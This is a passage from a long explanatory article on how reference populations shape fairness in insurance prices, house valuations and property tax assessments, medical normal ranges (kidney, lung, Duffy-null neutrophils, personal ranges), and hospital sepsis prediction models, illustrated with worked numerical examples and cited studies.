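| Woman, sports car | £500 | £660 | £600 |
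| Man, small car | £600 | £440 | £500 |
| Woman, small car | £400 | £440 | £500 |

With equal numbers of each car, both sets of prices raise the same total. But women with small cars, who cost the insurer least, pay £60 more than before, so the insurer now has a reason to advertise to them and avoid men with sports cars. Choosing the shares of men and women also means choosing a reference population. If the insurer used a population with 70 per cent men, a small car would cost £540. Prices free of proxy discrimination can still fail other tests of fairness, and *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* describes a model with such prices that satisfy none of the three best-known criteria for fairness between groups.

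The practical objection is that the insurer can't calculate the price without knowing each past customer's sex. Race is a harder case because American and British insurers say they don't collect it. The laws and customs that keep race out of the formula also keep it out of the records. An insurer can guess race from names and addresses, but any errors in its guesses carry over into the correction.

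Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive data to a trusted third party only in scrambled form. Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of men, who cost £600 each, and women, who cost £400 each, and each record has a one in five chance of showing the wrong sex. Customers recorded as men then average 0.8 × £600 + 0.2 × £400, or £560, and those recorded as women average £440. This £120 difference is 0.6 times the true difference, so dividing by 0.6 recovers the £200 without revealing anyone's sex for certain. The insurer sends the third party its customers' other details and claims, and the third party fits a separate model for each group and returns the averaged price. Zhang and colleagues also cover the case where the error rate is unknown.

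A premium can be unfair even when it is based on a corrected cost estimate. Insurers may charge more to customers who rarely shop around, and if those customers belong mostly to one group, that group will on average pay more than others who cost the same to insure. Huang and Hooker therefore test the premiums people are quoted. An auditor who does the same needs to know, or guess, the customers' race.

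## Which sales decide what a house is worth?

Most houses go years without a sale, but lenders and tax offices need a value in the meantime, so they usually have to estimate it from sales of other houses. A mortgage lender often asks an appraiser, who picks a few recent sales of similar houses nearby, called comparables, and adjusts their prices for any differences from the house being valued. Suppose three comparables sold for $290,000, $310,000 and $330,000, and the last has an extra bathroom worth $15,000. The appraiser subtracts $15,000 from the last price and averages the three to get $305,000.

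An automated valuation model instead learns from thousands or millions of sales how price varies with size, age, location and other features, then values every house in a county or country. Tax assessors can use either method. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, cite a 2019 survey in which only 16 per cent of assessors' offices used automated models. The rest used tables that give a price for each feature, comparables picked by hand, or other methods.

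### Three sales from the same streets

An estimate based on a few sales is imprecise. If the prices of similar houses vary around their market values with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the average of three has a standard error of about 6 per cent. About one in three valuations of a $300,000 house would then be wrong by more than $17,000. Where few houses sell, the appraiser has to use older sales or look further away, and either choice can bring in prices from a different market.

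Nearby sales can also carry old discrimination into new valuations. From the 1930s, US home valuations openly took account of the race of a neighbourhood's residents, until laws of the 1960s and 1970s banned the practice. An appraiser today may never think about race, but comparable sales from a Black neighbourhood still reflect whatever effect that history had on prices there.

The appraisal can then hold the next price down. Suppose a buyer offers $220,000 for a house, the appraiser values it at $200,000 from comparable sales, and the bank lends 80 per cent of the lower figure. The loan is $160,000 instead of $176,000, so the buyer must find another $16,000 or the seller must accept less. If the seller accepts $200,000, that sale becomes a comparable for the house next door.

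In *The Increasing Effect of Neighborhood Racial Composition on Housing Values, 1980–2015*, Korver-Glenn and Howell (2020) used Census Bureau data to compare homes of similar age and size in neighbourhoods of similar socioeconomic status. According to History News Network, the gap in home values between majority-white neighbourhoods and mainly Black and Latino ones grew from about $86,000 in 1980 to $164,000 in 2015, and the sociologists put much of the blame on comparable sales.

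Those figures came from home values that residents reported. *Appraised* (Howell and Korver-Glenn, 2022) instead used actual appraisals, 47.3 million of them by Valuation Review's count, from metropolitan areas with at least 500,000 people. Appraisers valued homes in white neighbourhoods at double those in communities of color. The difference was $371,000 for similar homes in neighbourhoods with the same socioeconomic status and comparable amenities.

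These gaps are large, but they don't show how much the appraisers' method adds to them. If buyers pay less for a house in a Black neighbourhood, an accurate forecast of its price will be lower too, even if the appraiser has chosen the comparables perfectly. Some of the difference may also reflect neighbourhood features missing from the data. Measuring the method's effect would require comparing appraisals with the prices buyers had already agreed to pay.

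Choosing comparable sales from a similar white neighbourhood would avoid passing on the lower local prices, but the valuation would no longer predict what the house would sell for. A bank that had to sell the house after a default would get the local price. Which sales to use depends on whether the valuation is meant to estimate the usual local price or a fair one.

### Valued at 120 per cent, or at 90

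Pooled models have a different fault, which is that they pull unusual houses towards the average. Consider a town where two-thirds of the houses are worth $100,000 and one-third $400,000, so the mean is $200,000. As in the shrinkage formula used earlier for small trades, the model gives 80 per cent of the weight to the house's own evidence and 20 per cent to the mean:

valuation = 0.8 × true value + 0.2 × $200,000

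| True value | Valuation | Valuation as share of true value | Fair tax at 1% | Tax charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $120,000 | 120% | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| $400,000 | $360,000 | 90% | $4,000 | $3,600 |

The town collects the same total as it would with perfect valuations, but each owner of a cheap house pays $200 too much and each owner of an expensive one pays $400 too little. Economists call such a tax regressive because owners of cheaper houses pay a larger share of their home's value.

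An assessor can cause this without bias or corruption. Suppose ten houses have the same age, floor area and number of bedrooms in the assessor's records. Five have new kitchens and sell for $250,000, and five have damp walls and sell for $150,000. The best single estimate for all ten is $200,000. It is right on average, but owners of the damp houses pay tax on 133 per cent of their homes' value and the other owners on 80 per cent. Buyers see the damp and the kitchens when they view a house, while assessors mostly work from records and what they can see from the street. In the United States, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches generally keeps assessors out of a house unless they have permission.

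If a model makes the best possible use of its data, the average weight on a house's own value equals the share of the variation in prices that the model explains. Berry (2021), in *Reassessing the Property Tax*, found that assessed values explained only 46 per cent of this variation in the average US county. With a weight of 0.46, the $100,000 house would be valued at $154,000 and the $400,000 house at $292,000, or 154 and 73 per cent of their true values.

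That is roughly the size of the gap Berry found in 26 million home sales from 2007 to 2016. Berry compared each price with the assessed value in force at the time. On average, the ratio of assessed value to price was twice as high for the cheapest tenth of homes in a jurisdiction as for the most expensive tenth. The elasticity of the ratio with respect to price was −0.34, so the ratio falls by about a fifth when the price doubles. (Berry says 34 per cent, but 2 to the power of −0.34 is 0.79.) In Chicago, 1,015 properties sold for exactly $100,000, and their assessments implied an average value of $151,585. For the 149 that sold for exactly $1 million, the average implied value was $647,030.

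### Is it only noise in the sale prices?

Part of this pattern would appear even if assessors made no mistakes. In Berry's example, two identical neighbouring homes are each worth $100,000, but one seller bargains well and gets $105,000 while the other gets $95,000. An assessor who correctly values both at $100,000 seems to undervalue the more expensive home, at 95 per cent of its price, and overvalue the cheaper one, at 105 per cent.

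Berry tested how much noise this explanation would need by treating every assessment as correct and adding random errors to create artificial sale prices. Errors of 10 per cent produced an elasticity of only −0.02. To match the real data, the errors had to be 35 to 40 per cent of the price, far more than bargaining luck could plausibly cause. Berry also followed 1.7 million homes that sold twice, at least three years apart. The first sale price predicted the second much better than the first assessment did, so the gap between price and assessment contained real information about the house.

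Neighbourhood averages are another check, because luck in individual sales should cancel out across a neighbourhood. Chicago's legal assessment level was 10 per cent of market value. When Berry ranked homes by the typical value in their census tract, the average assessment was about 16 per cent of price in the cheapest tenth and 8.5 per cent in the most expensive tenth. Nationally, the evidence is somewhat weaker. Ranking homes by their own sale prices showed a regressive pattern in 1,701 of 1,749 counties. Ranking them by neighbourhood value showed a regressive pattern in 1,193 counties and a statistically significant pattern in the opposite direction in 172. Berry thinks the true number of regressive counties lies between 1,193 and 1,701, since the neighbourhood test misses unequal treatment within a neighbourhood.

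House prices may also reflect unfair taxes. If buyers expect to pay $200 a year too much in tax on a house and want a 5 per cent return on their money, they will offer $4,000 less for it. The lower price makes up for the overcharge, so the loss falls on whoever owned the house when the overcharge began. Berry accepts this in principle but notes that most studies find prices adjust only partly, and that buyers can't allow for changes they don't foresee.

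### Who lives in the overvalued houses

Avenancio-León and Howard (2021), in *The Assessment Gap*, asked whether the errors fall more heavily on minority homeowners. Using tax records for 118 million homes and 53 million transactions, they compared each home's assessment just before a sale with its sale price (Equitable Growth, *Misvaluations in local property tax assessments cause the tax burden to fall*). Within the same taxing area, the ratio of assessment to price was 12.7 per cent higher for Black homeowners than for white ones, and 9.8 per cent higher for Black and Hispanic homeowners together. This typically cost them an extra $300 to $390 a year.

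Avenancio-León and Howard found that Black and Hispanic sellers received 2 to 3 per cent more for similar homes, so lower prices for minority sellers don't explain the gap. They traced it partly to assessments that tracked the features of the house itself fairly well but responded too little to differences between neighbourhoods. Appeals also widened the gap. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, minority owners were less likely to appeal and less likely to win, and they got smaller reductions when they won.

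Berry cites a study by Natee Amornsiripanitch which found that, after accounting for home prices, assessors did not overvalue Black owners' homes on average. Both findings can be true. If assessors overvalue cheap homes whoever owns them, and Black families more often own cheap homes, then Black owners as a group pay more tax relative to their homes' value, even if there is no gap between homes of equal price. A family can then lose twice, because nearby sales lead to a low price when it sells its house and the assessor's average leads to a high valuation for its taxes.

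### More data, or a different penalty

Better data make valuations less regressive. Smith and colleagues built two simple models for each of 2,059 counties, one using three features of a house and the other using every feature available. With the fuller model, accuracy and regressivity both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. When they added Census figures on neighbourhood income, education and similar traits to existing assessments in 1,619 counties, both measures changed significantly in 238 and both improved in 229. The Census figures did not include race, but adding them lowered valuations on average in areas where more than about 30 per cent of residents were Black.

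A more flexible model doesn't guarantee the same result. In *Fair Property Tax*, Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on Cook County sales. A boosted model like the county assessor's missed the sale price by $75,655 on average, against $90,092 for a linear formula. But its price-related bias, roughly the change in the ratio of valuation to price when a home's value doubles, was −0.091, against −0.016 for the linear formula. Assessors conventionally want this figure between −0.05 and 0.05. Smith and colleagues show algebraically that equally accurate models can differ in fairness. Of two models with the same squared error and average bias, the one whose valuations spread more widely is less regressive.

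Acevedo Villena and colleagues then changed what the model tries to minimise during training. In one version, an error on a sale counts for more the further its price lies from the typical price:

weight = 1 + ρ × (log price − average log price)²

With ρ near 1, an error on a house at a third of the typical price counts a little over twice as much as one on a typical house. This weighting moved the bias from −0.088 to −0.045 on sales the model had not seen. On 2025 sales it moved the bias from −0.103 to −0.062, which is still outside the conventional range. Accuracy in dollars hardly changed, but error on the logarithmic scale rose by 3.1 and 1.7 per cent respectively.

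The assessor could also leave the training alone and stretch the finished valuations. In the invented town, moving each valuation to 1.25 times its distance from the mean would undo the pull exactly. A real model's valuations also contain errors, and stretching magnifies them. When Acevedo Villena and colleagues stretched the valuations enough to remove the trend, the average error rose from $75,976 to $87,182. They also warn that, because sale prices are noisy, removing the trend would not prove that the valuations were fair.

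### An assessor that shows its model

The Cook County Assessor's Office publishes its model's code and data. It also supplied the sales records for the tests by Acevedo Villena and colleagues, two of whom work there. Its openness followed a scandal over Chicago's assessments, which Berry's earlier analysis had estimated wrongly shifted about $2.2 billion in tax from high-value to low-value properties, according to the University of Chicago's *Property tax burdens fall on nation's lowest-income homeowners, study finds*. The coverage contributed to the assessor's defeat at the next election. Smith and colleagues report that owners in the bottom 70 per cent of the price range have saved more than a billion dollars in tax since the method changed.

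The Cook County Assessor's Office has to decide which sales to train its model on. Slides from the IAAO (2024), the assessors' professional association, show that following its standard on invalid sales would remove about one sale in ten. The office's *Home Value Report* explains the model's estimate for each home to owners, and in 2026 it covers the reassessment of the south and west suburbs. Analysts then review the values neighbourhood by neighbourhood and may change them, so the final assessment can differ from the model's estimate.

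The public code now includes one of the new training penalties as an option, but Acevedo Villena and colleagues have not measured its effect on the assessments owners receive. Appeals can undo part of any improvement. Between 2021 and 2023, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes in the county appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

### The US rule for automated valuations

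Mortgage lenders rarely publish their valuation models, but since 1 October 2025 they have had to control the models' quality. Six federal agencies, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), issued the rule, which is set out in FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). Lenders must ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulated data, avoid conflicts of interest, test and review random samples, and comply with anti-discrimination law (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The rule covers mortgages, so it does not bind tax assessors.

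The agencies left lenders to choose their own methods. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Finalize Automated Valuation Model Rule* (2024) notes that they gave no guidance on how to make sure a model complies with fair-lending law. In the invented town, total valuations equal total prices, so a lender that compared only the totals in its random sample would pass the model. Assessors use a more sensitive test, the price-related differential, which divides the average ratio of valuation to price by the ratio of the totals. The average of 120, 120 and 90 per cent is 110 per cent, and the ratio of the totals is 100 per cent, so the differential is 1.10, well above the usual upper limit of 1.03.

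Neither test covers the appraisers' side of the market. In their opinion piece *Mortgage lending transparency matters more than ever*, Goldstein and Squires (2026) report that the Trump administration repealed Biden-era requirements to collect appraisal data. They see the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which Congress has since passed, as a chance to resume collecting it.

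## How are medical normal ranges set, and whom do they misjudge?

A laboratory sets the normal range for a blood test by deciding in advance which people count as healthy and measuring them. It has to do this because a blood test, unlike a house valuation, has nothing like a later sale price to check it against. The laboratory then prints that group's range beside everyone else's results.

### Who counts as healthy

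Laboratories set normal ranges by measuring people they call reference individuals. Timbrell explains that staff select them by criteria such as medical history, a physical examination or other tests. Guidelines from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) call for at least 120 people in every subgroup that gets its own range. *Assay performance verification and reference interval establishment for PIVKA-II* describes a study that recruited 2,253 healthy adults to set ranges by age and sex for one marker of liver cancer.

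The minimum of 120 people comes from probability. When 120 results are put in order, the third lowest and third highest mark the ends of the central 95 per cent. The chance that all 120 people lie above the population's true 2.5th percentile is 0.975 to the power of 120, or 4.8 per cent. The laboratory can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true limit is no lower than its lowest result. With 118 people, its confidence would be just below 95 per cent. Even with 120, about three people determine each limit, so one volunteer with an undiagnosed illness can move it.

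Recruiting 120 people per subgroup for every test would be expensive, so laboratories usually adopt a range from the test's manufacturer or another laboratory and check it on 20 local people. The range passes if at least 18 of the 20 results fall inside it. If not, staff test another 20 people, and if that fails too, they look for another range. *Verification of harmonized reference intervals in Croatia* (2026) describes such a check. The researchers excluded 36 of the 136 volunteers, six of them because of chronic illness or a recent hospital stay.

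The check catches only large mismatches. A range that fits the local population perfectly passes on the first attempt 92 per cent of the time. In the invented blood test above, the majority's range flagged 17 per cent of a smaller group's healthy members. If all 20 volunteers came from that group, the range would still pass 31 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 53 per cent of the time within two attempts. According to *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories*, most laboratories pay little attention even to this check.

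The healthy people whom laboratories use to set normal ranges tend to be young, because laboratories leave out people who take medicines, and older people are more likely to take them. *Precision Medicine* (2025) warns that a chronically ill old patient is therefore compared with much younger, healthy people. A result that is fine for the patient's age may be flagged as abnormal, while one that should cause concern may look normal.

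### When to split a range

Laboratories commonly split ranges by age and sex, and some have split them by race. For deciding when a split is worthwhile, CLSI recommends a test devised by Harris and Boyd. It compares the means of two groups of healthy people:

z = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s is each group's standard deviation and n its size. The groups get separate ranges if z exceeds 3 × √((n₁ + n₂)/240), or if one standard deviation is more than 1.5 times the other. With an ordinary significance test, even a trivial gap would be significant in a large enough sample. This cut-off rises with sample size, so for two groups of equal size and spread it always corresponds to a gap of 0.39 standard deviations. *Age-specific reference intervals for serum IgG, IgA, and IgM* (2026) used a similar comparison between neighbouring age groups of Brazilian children, with particular attention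 to the first year of life, when antibody levels change fast.

The test shows that two groups differ, but not why. The cause may be inherited biology, or it may be polluted air, poverty or untreated disease. If it is one of the latter, a separate range would treat its effects as normal, as a growth curve drawn from underfed children does with poor growth. Doctors have had to decide how to handle such differences in tests of kidneys, lungs and white blood cells.

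### Kidney function and the factor of 1.159

Muscles produce creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, so a high level in the blood suggests weak kidneys. Doctors convert the level into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. An eGFR below 60 that lasts three months counts as chronic kidney disease. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR is 20 or less.

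The 2009 equation from CKD-EPI, a research consortium, included race. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

The 2021 version has no race term, and the consortium re-estimated the other numbers:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The table gives the results for a man of 60.

| Creatinine | 2009, not Black | 2009, Black | 2021, everyone |
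|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 59 | 69 | 63 |
| 1.4 | 54 | 63 | 58 |
| 3.5 | 17.9 | 20.8 | 19.2 |

With a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, a Black man is classified as having kidney disease under the new kidney-function equation but not the old one. At 1.3, a white man is classified as having it under the old equation but not the new one. At 3.5, the old equation did not let a Black man start accruing waiting time for a transplant, while a white man with the same result was already accruing it.

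The factor of 1.159 for Black patients reflected their higher average creatinine at the same level of kidney function. Critics objected that clinics recorded race inconsistently and that nobody knew which figure to use for a patient of mixed race. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how a task force of two American kidney organisations spent September 2020 to June 2021 weighing 26 ways to estimate kidney function.

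The simplest change would have been to delete the race factor from the 2009 equation without refitting the rest. According to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*, this would have raised the share of Black adults classed as having kidney disease from 5.8 to 10.4 per cent, an increase of 981,038 people. But according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*, deleting the factor this way makes the equation underestimate Black adults' kidney function more. The 2021 equation was refitted without the factor. Its estimates are somewhat too low for Black patients and somewhat too high for others, and it reduced the estimated number of Americans with kidney disease from 29.6 to 26.9 million.

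*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues that this was a mistake. An eGFR of 75 corresponded to about the same measured kidney function in Black and non-Black patients under the 2009 equation, but it corresponds to very different levels under the 2021 equation. The old equation was therefore calibrated within each race, and the new one is not. The paper also objects that the task force's push for immediate adoption precluded debate.

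European laboratories have been slower to adopt the 2021 equation, partly because they see fewer Black patients and it fits white patients less well. Their federation still supports the 2009 equation, without the factor for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*. In *When equations disagree* (2025), up to 29 per cent of patients no longer met the criteria for kidney disease after a switch to the 2021 equation, which could delay their referral to a specialist. The effect was much smaller in *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026), a study of 21,617 people in Amsterdam. Kidney disease diagnoses there became modestly more common among people of African ancestry, and the two equations otherwise agreed almost completely.

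The label "Black" also covers different reference populations. According to *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025), the Black participants whose data were used to develop the American equation were African Americans, while those used for a competing European equation came from France, Ivory Coast and Congo.

Measuring cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys clear, could settle part of the dispute because it gives estimates that don't depend on race. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the 2021 equation using both creatinine and cystatin C is more accurate than either alone and leaves a smaller gap between Black and other patients. However, the cystatin C test is relatively expensive, and many laboratories don't offer it.

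### Giving back waiting time

The choice of kidney function equation matters most near a threshold that controls access to treatment. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (2025) checked diabetes drug doses for 300 Black patients and found that the choice made little difference. It mattered a great deal for transplants, because waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney.

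The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US transplant waiting list, has required race-neutral estimates of kidney function since July 2022. Since January 2023, it has also required hospitals to review their past records. Black candidates now get the waiting time that a race-neutral equation would have given them, as described in OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

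By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received earlier wait-time start dates, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026). The study, led by Rohan Khazanchi, found that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving some people up the list could have reduced transplants for others, but the rate for other candidates did not change significantly.

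Missing records limited the remedy for patients the old kidney equation had misjudged. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) covers 274 eligible transplant candidates at one hospital. Only 109 received extra waiting time, which ranged from one month to 21 years. Another 104 had no laboratory result from the right period, and nine had died. Patients who saw a doctor late, or whose clinic kept poor records, could not prove how much waiting time they had lost under the old equation.

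### One lung formula or several

A lung test measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. A formula predicts the healthy value from age, sex and height, and doctors generally call a result abnormal if it falls within the lowest 5 per cent of the range for healthy people, which means a z-score below about −1.64. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published separate formulas for White, Black, North East Asian and South East Asian people.

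In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single formula, GLI Global, for everyone. It is a weighted average of the older race-specific formulas, so *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* stresses that "race neutral" describes only how a doctor picks the formula.

Suppose the predicted volume for men of a certain age and height is 4.8 litres under the White formula, 4.1 under the Black one and 4.5 under the global one, with a standard deviation of 0.55 litres in each.

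| Patient | Race-specific z-score | Global z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Black man, 3.5 litres | −1.1, normal | −1.8, low |
| White man, 3.8 litres | −1.8, low | −1.3, normal |

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the global formula increased the number of Black people classified as having restriction, meaning abnormally small lung volume, by nearly 40 per cent. The formula also gave more than a fifth of Black people in the study a more severe rating.

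Diao, He and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* that removing race from the equations could change the diagnosis of 12.5 million people in the US, the official impairment rating of 8.16 million, the eligibility of 2.28 million for certain jobs and the disability compensation of 413,000 veterans. Yearly payments to Black veterans might rise by more than $1 billion, and payments to white veterans might fall by $0.5 billion. A low result can help someone qualify for disability pay, but the same person may also fail the medical test for a job such as firefighting.

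*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) defends the race-specific formulas. In its data, every prediction model fit worse without race on a measure similar to the Akaike criterion described earlier. If the race-specific formulas are right, the global one misses 30 per cent of white patients with restriction. In a national survey, the White formula put 37 per cent of Black participants below the limit, while the Black formula put about 9 per cent there. The researchers who published that result interpreted the gap as underdiagnosis by the Black formula, but the paper argues that it could equally show overdiagnosis by the White one.

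Fit alone isn't enough to choose between these readings, because a separate formula would also fit a group whose lungs had been shrunk by polluted air. Deaths and later illness are better evidence. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) cites studies in which low lung function had similar implications for survival whatever the patient's race, and in which adjusting for race did not improve the prediction of clinical events. Diao and colleagues likewise found the race-specific and race-neutral approaches about equally accurate at predicting symptoms and deaths, including deaths among people waiting for a transplant. This evidence weakens the case for separate formulas, but it doesn't show that the limit should be based on the average of four formulas.

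### A blood type that lowers the count

Critics complained that separate kidney and lung norms for Black patients hid disease. For neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, the problem is that a shared norm makes healthy people look ill.

A genetic variant common in people of African and some Middle Eastern ancestry leaves red blood cells without a protein called the Duffy antigen. People with this Duffy-null blood type have 30 to 40 per cent fewer neutrophils in their blood but no higher risk of infection, according to *Medical haematology trial eligibility and the Duffy null‐associated neutrophil count* (Tsiamita, Aiken and colleagues, 2025). The usual lower limits of normal, 1,500 or 2,000 cells per microlitre, are based on people of European ancestry. *The Duffy-null genotype and risk of infection* found that at any one time 21 per cent of Duffy-null people had counts below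 2,000, compared with 1.1 per cent of others.

A low neutrophil count can block treatment. Clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, occasionally destroys neutrophils, so doctors monitor patients' counts and may stop the drug if they fall too low. *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias* (2025) reports that Black patients in the UK are half as likely as others to receive clozapine, and suggests that misread neutrophil counts are one of probably many reasons. A case report published in September 2026 describes a woman with leukaemia whose doctors repeatedly cut her drug dose because of low counts, which may have delayed her remission. They discovered only later that she was Duffy-null.

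Cancer trials use similar limits on neutrophil counts. *Systematic Duffy phenotyping reveals high prevalence of Duffy-null genotype among neutropenic patients* (2026) estimates that these limits exclude nearly 20 to 30 per cent of healthy Duffy-null people. Other Duffy-null people have had bone marrow biopsies to look for a disease they didn't have. In one study, 63 per cent of African American patients who had a biopsy for an isolated low neutrophil count carried the Duffy-null variant. The biopsy costs about $6,000 at the hospital described in *Frequency of benign neutropenia among Black versus White individuals*, far more than a Duffy test.

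A separate range for Black patients would be a poor solution. Only about 60 to 65 per cent of African Americans are Duffy-null, so lowering the limit for all of them would miss real deficiencies in the rest. Country of birth doesn't work either, since 11.2 per cent of the Duffy-null patients in the 2026 study were born in Spain. *The Duffy-null phenotype in Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends basing the range on blood type. Among blood donors in the Saudi province of Jazan, the central range for Duffy-null people was 1,140 to 5,290. The hospital's lower limit was 2,500, and 50.9 per cent of the Saudi participants fell below it.

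The main reason for caution is that trial limits protect patients. Chemotherapy lowers the count further, and evidence that untreated Duffy-null people have no extra infections doesn't show how low a starting count is safe during treatment. Evidence from children is reassuring, but it doesn't cover chemotherapy. Of 115 children investigated for an isolated low count, 49 had the Duffy-related kind, and 29 of those had counts below 500. Over a median of two and a half years, they had no more infections than the others.

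### The patient as the reference population

If a patient has several earlier results, a new one can be compared with those instead of with a reference group. Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype*, studied routine blood counts from American outpatients over 20 years. Each person's results stayed close to a personal set point, and the 95 per cent range around it was typically less than half as wide as the range for the population. One patient's white cell count stayed between 4.5 and 8.1 thousand per microlitre, while the hospital's normal range ran from 4.5 to 11. A result of 9.5 would be unusual for that patient but within the hospital's normal range.

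The set points were so individual that, across nine measures, only about 2 per cent of other people fell within an average patient's ranges. For nearly every measure, a result outside the patient's personal range was more strongly linked to death than one outside the standard range.

Few people have a long record of tests taken while they were well. Røys, Viste and colleagues (2025), in *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals*, therefore combine a patient's results with the population mean, using the shrinkage formula from the earlier section on small trades. A single earlier result gets a weight of 0.92 for creatinine, which differs much more between people than within one person, but only 0.43 for the hormone cortisol.

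Suppose that, for the invented blood test from earlier, the population mean is 100, the standard deviation is 10, and differences between people account for four-fifths of the variance.

| Earlier results, averaging 110 | Expected next result | Personal range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80.4–119.6 |
| 1 | 108 | 96.2–119.8 |
| 5 | 109.5 | 100.0–119.1 |

A result of 90 is normal under the first row and abnormal under the other two. When Røys and colleagues tried the method on 30 healthy volunteers, it flagged 0.3 per cent of albumin results, compared with 4.7 per cent under the standard range, which kept flagging the same people. But the method assumes that everyone's results fluctuate equally, and for cortisol one version flagged 16.4 per cent of the volunteers' results.

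A more serious problem is that a long-standing illness becomes part of a person's baseline. The 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 has an eGFR of 58, which counts as kidney disease if it lasts. But if his last five results were all 1.4, the formula gives his own record a weight of 98 per cent, so another 1.4 looks normal. Foy and colleagues found that liver disease and an underactive thyroid did move people's set points.

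In *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers*, Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) tested personal ranges on nearly 2 billion results from 30 blood tests. They compared three kinds of range and counted any result outside the standard range as abnormal under all three.

| Patients | Standard range | Purely personal range | Combined range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli outpatients | 29.6% | 46.8% | 39.1% |
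| US intensive care | 50.2% | 68.1% | 55.8% |
| Korean surgery patients | 35.1% | 57.0% | 42.5% |

Among the Israeli outpatients, a flag from the purely personal range had almost no link with later death. Foy and colleagues may have found a more favourable result partly because they used the average within-person spread for that comparison. Shah and colleagues instead estimated each patient's spread from that patient's own results, sometimes only five. When the mean and standard deviation come from five results, a steady patient's sixth result will be more than two standard deviations from the mean about 14 per cent of the time.

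The combined range comes from a neural network that Shah and colleagues call NORMA. It is trained to predict a patient's next result from their age, sex and earlier results, each labelled low, normal or high by the standard range. To get a personal range, the researchers have it predict the next result on the condition that this result is normal. The condition applies however long the record is, so results from years of illness can't gradually replace the population's norm.

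Among outpatients whose results were normal by the standard range, 30 of every 100 people flagged by the combined range died within ten years, compared with 24 of every 100 flagged by the purely personal one. About half of the combined range's flags came before a flag from the standard range, by a median of 8.7 months. Overall, though, the combined range predicted deaths no better than the standard range, and no trial has yet tested whether earlier flags help patients. The combined range also doesn't help healthy people whose usual values fall outside the standard range, as many Duffy-null people's neutrophil counts do.

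### A sepsis model tuned to each hospital

Prediction models also depend on whose records set their norms. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it with the same fixed weights. In tests by outside researchers, its AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5, ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that Epic's models did worse in outside tests than in the company's own.

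One likely reason is that the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a clue. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the clue's value depends on local habits. Sepsis rates also differ between hospitals. Suppose a model trained at a hospital where 7.1 per cent of patients develop sepsis gives a patient a 20 per cent risk. At a hospital where the rate is 2.2 per cent, the odds of sepsis before any tests are 0.29 times as high. If the patient's symptoms mean the same in both places, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.074, and the risk is about 7 per cent. Correcting a model's scores in this way is called recalibration. It can't help if the symptoms themselves predict sepsis differently at the new hospital, which then has to retrain the model on its own patients.

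The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, released in 2022, can be tuned on a health system's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each tuned it this way beforehand. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

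| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Even after local tuning, the alarm threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases varied between systems. At that threshold, a score of 30 would trigger the alarm in Michigan and Oregon but not in Georgia or Ohio. Most flagged patients did not have sepsis, and staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case starting in the next 12 hours.

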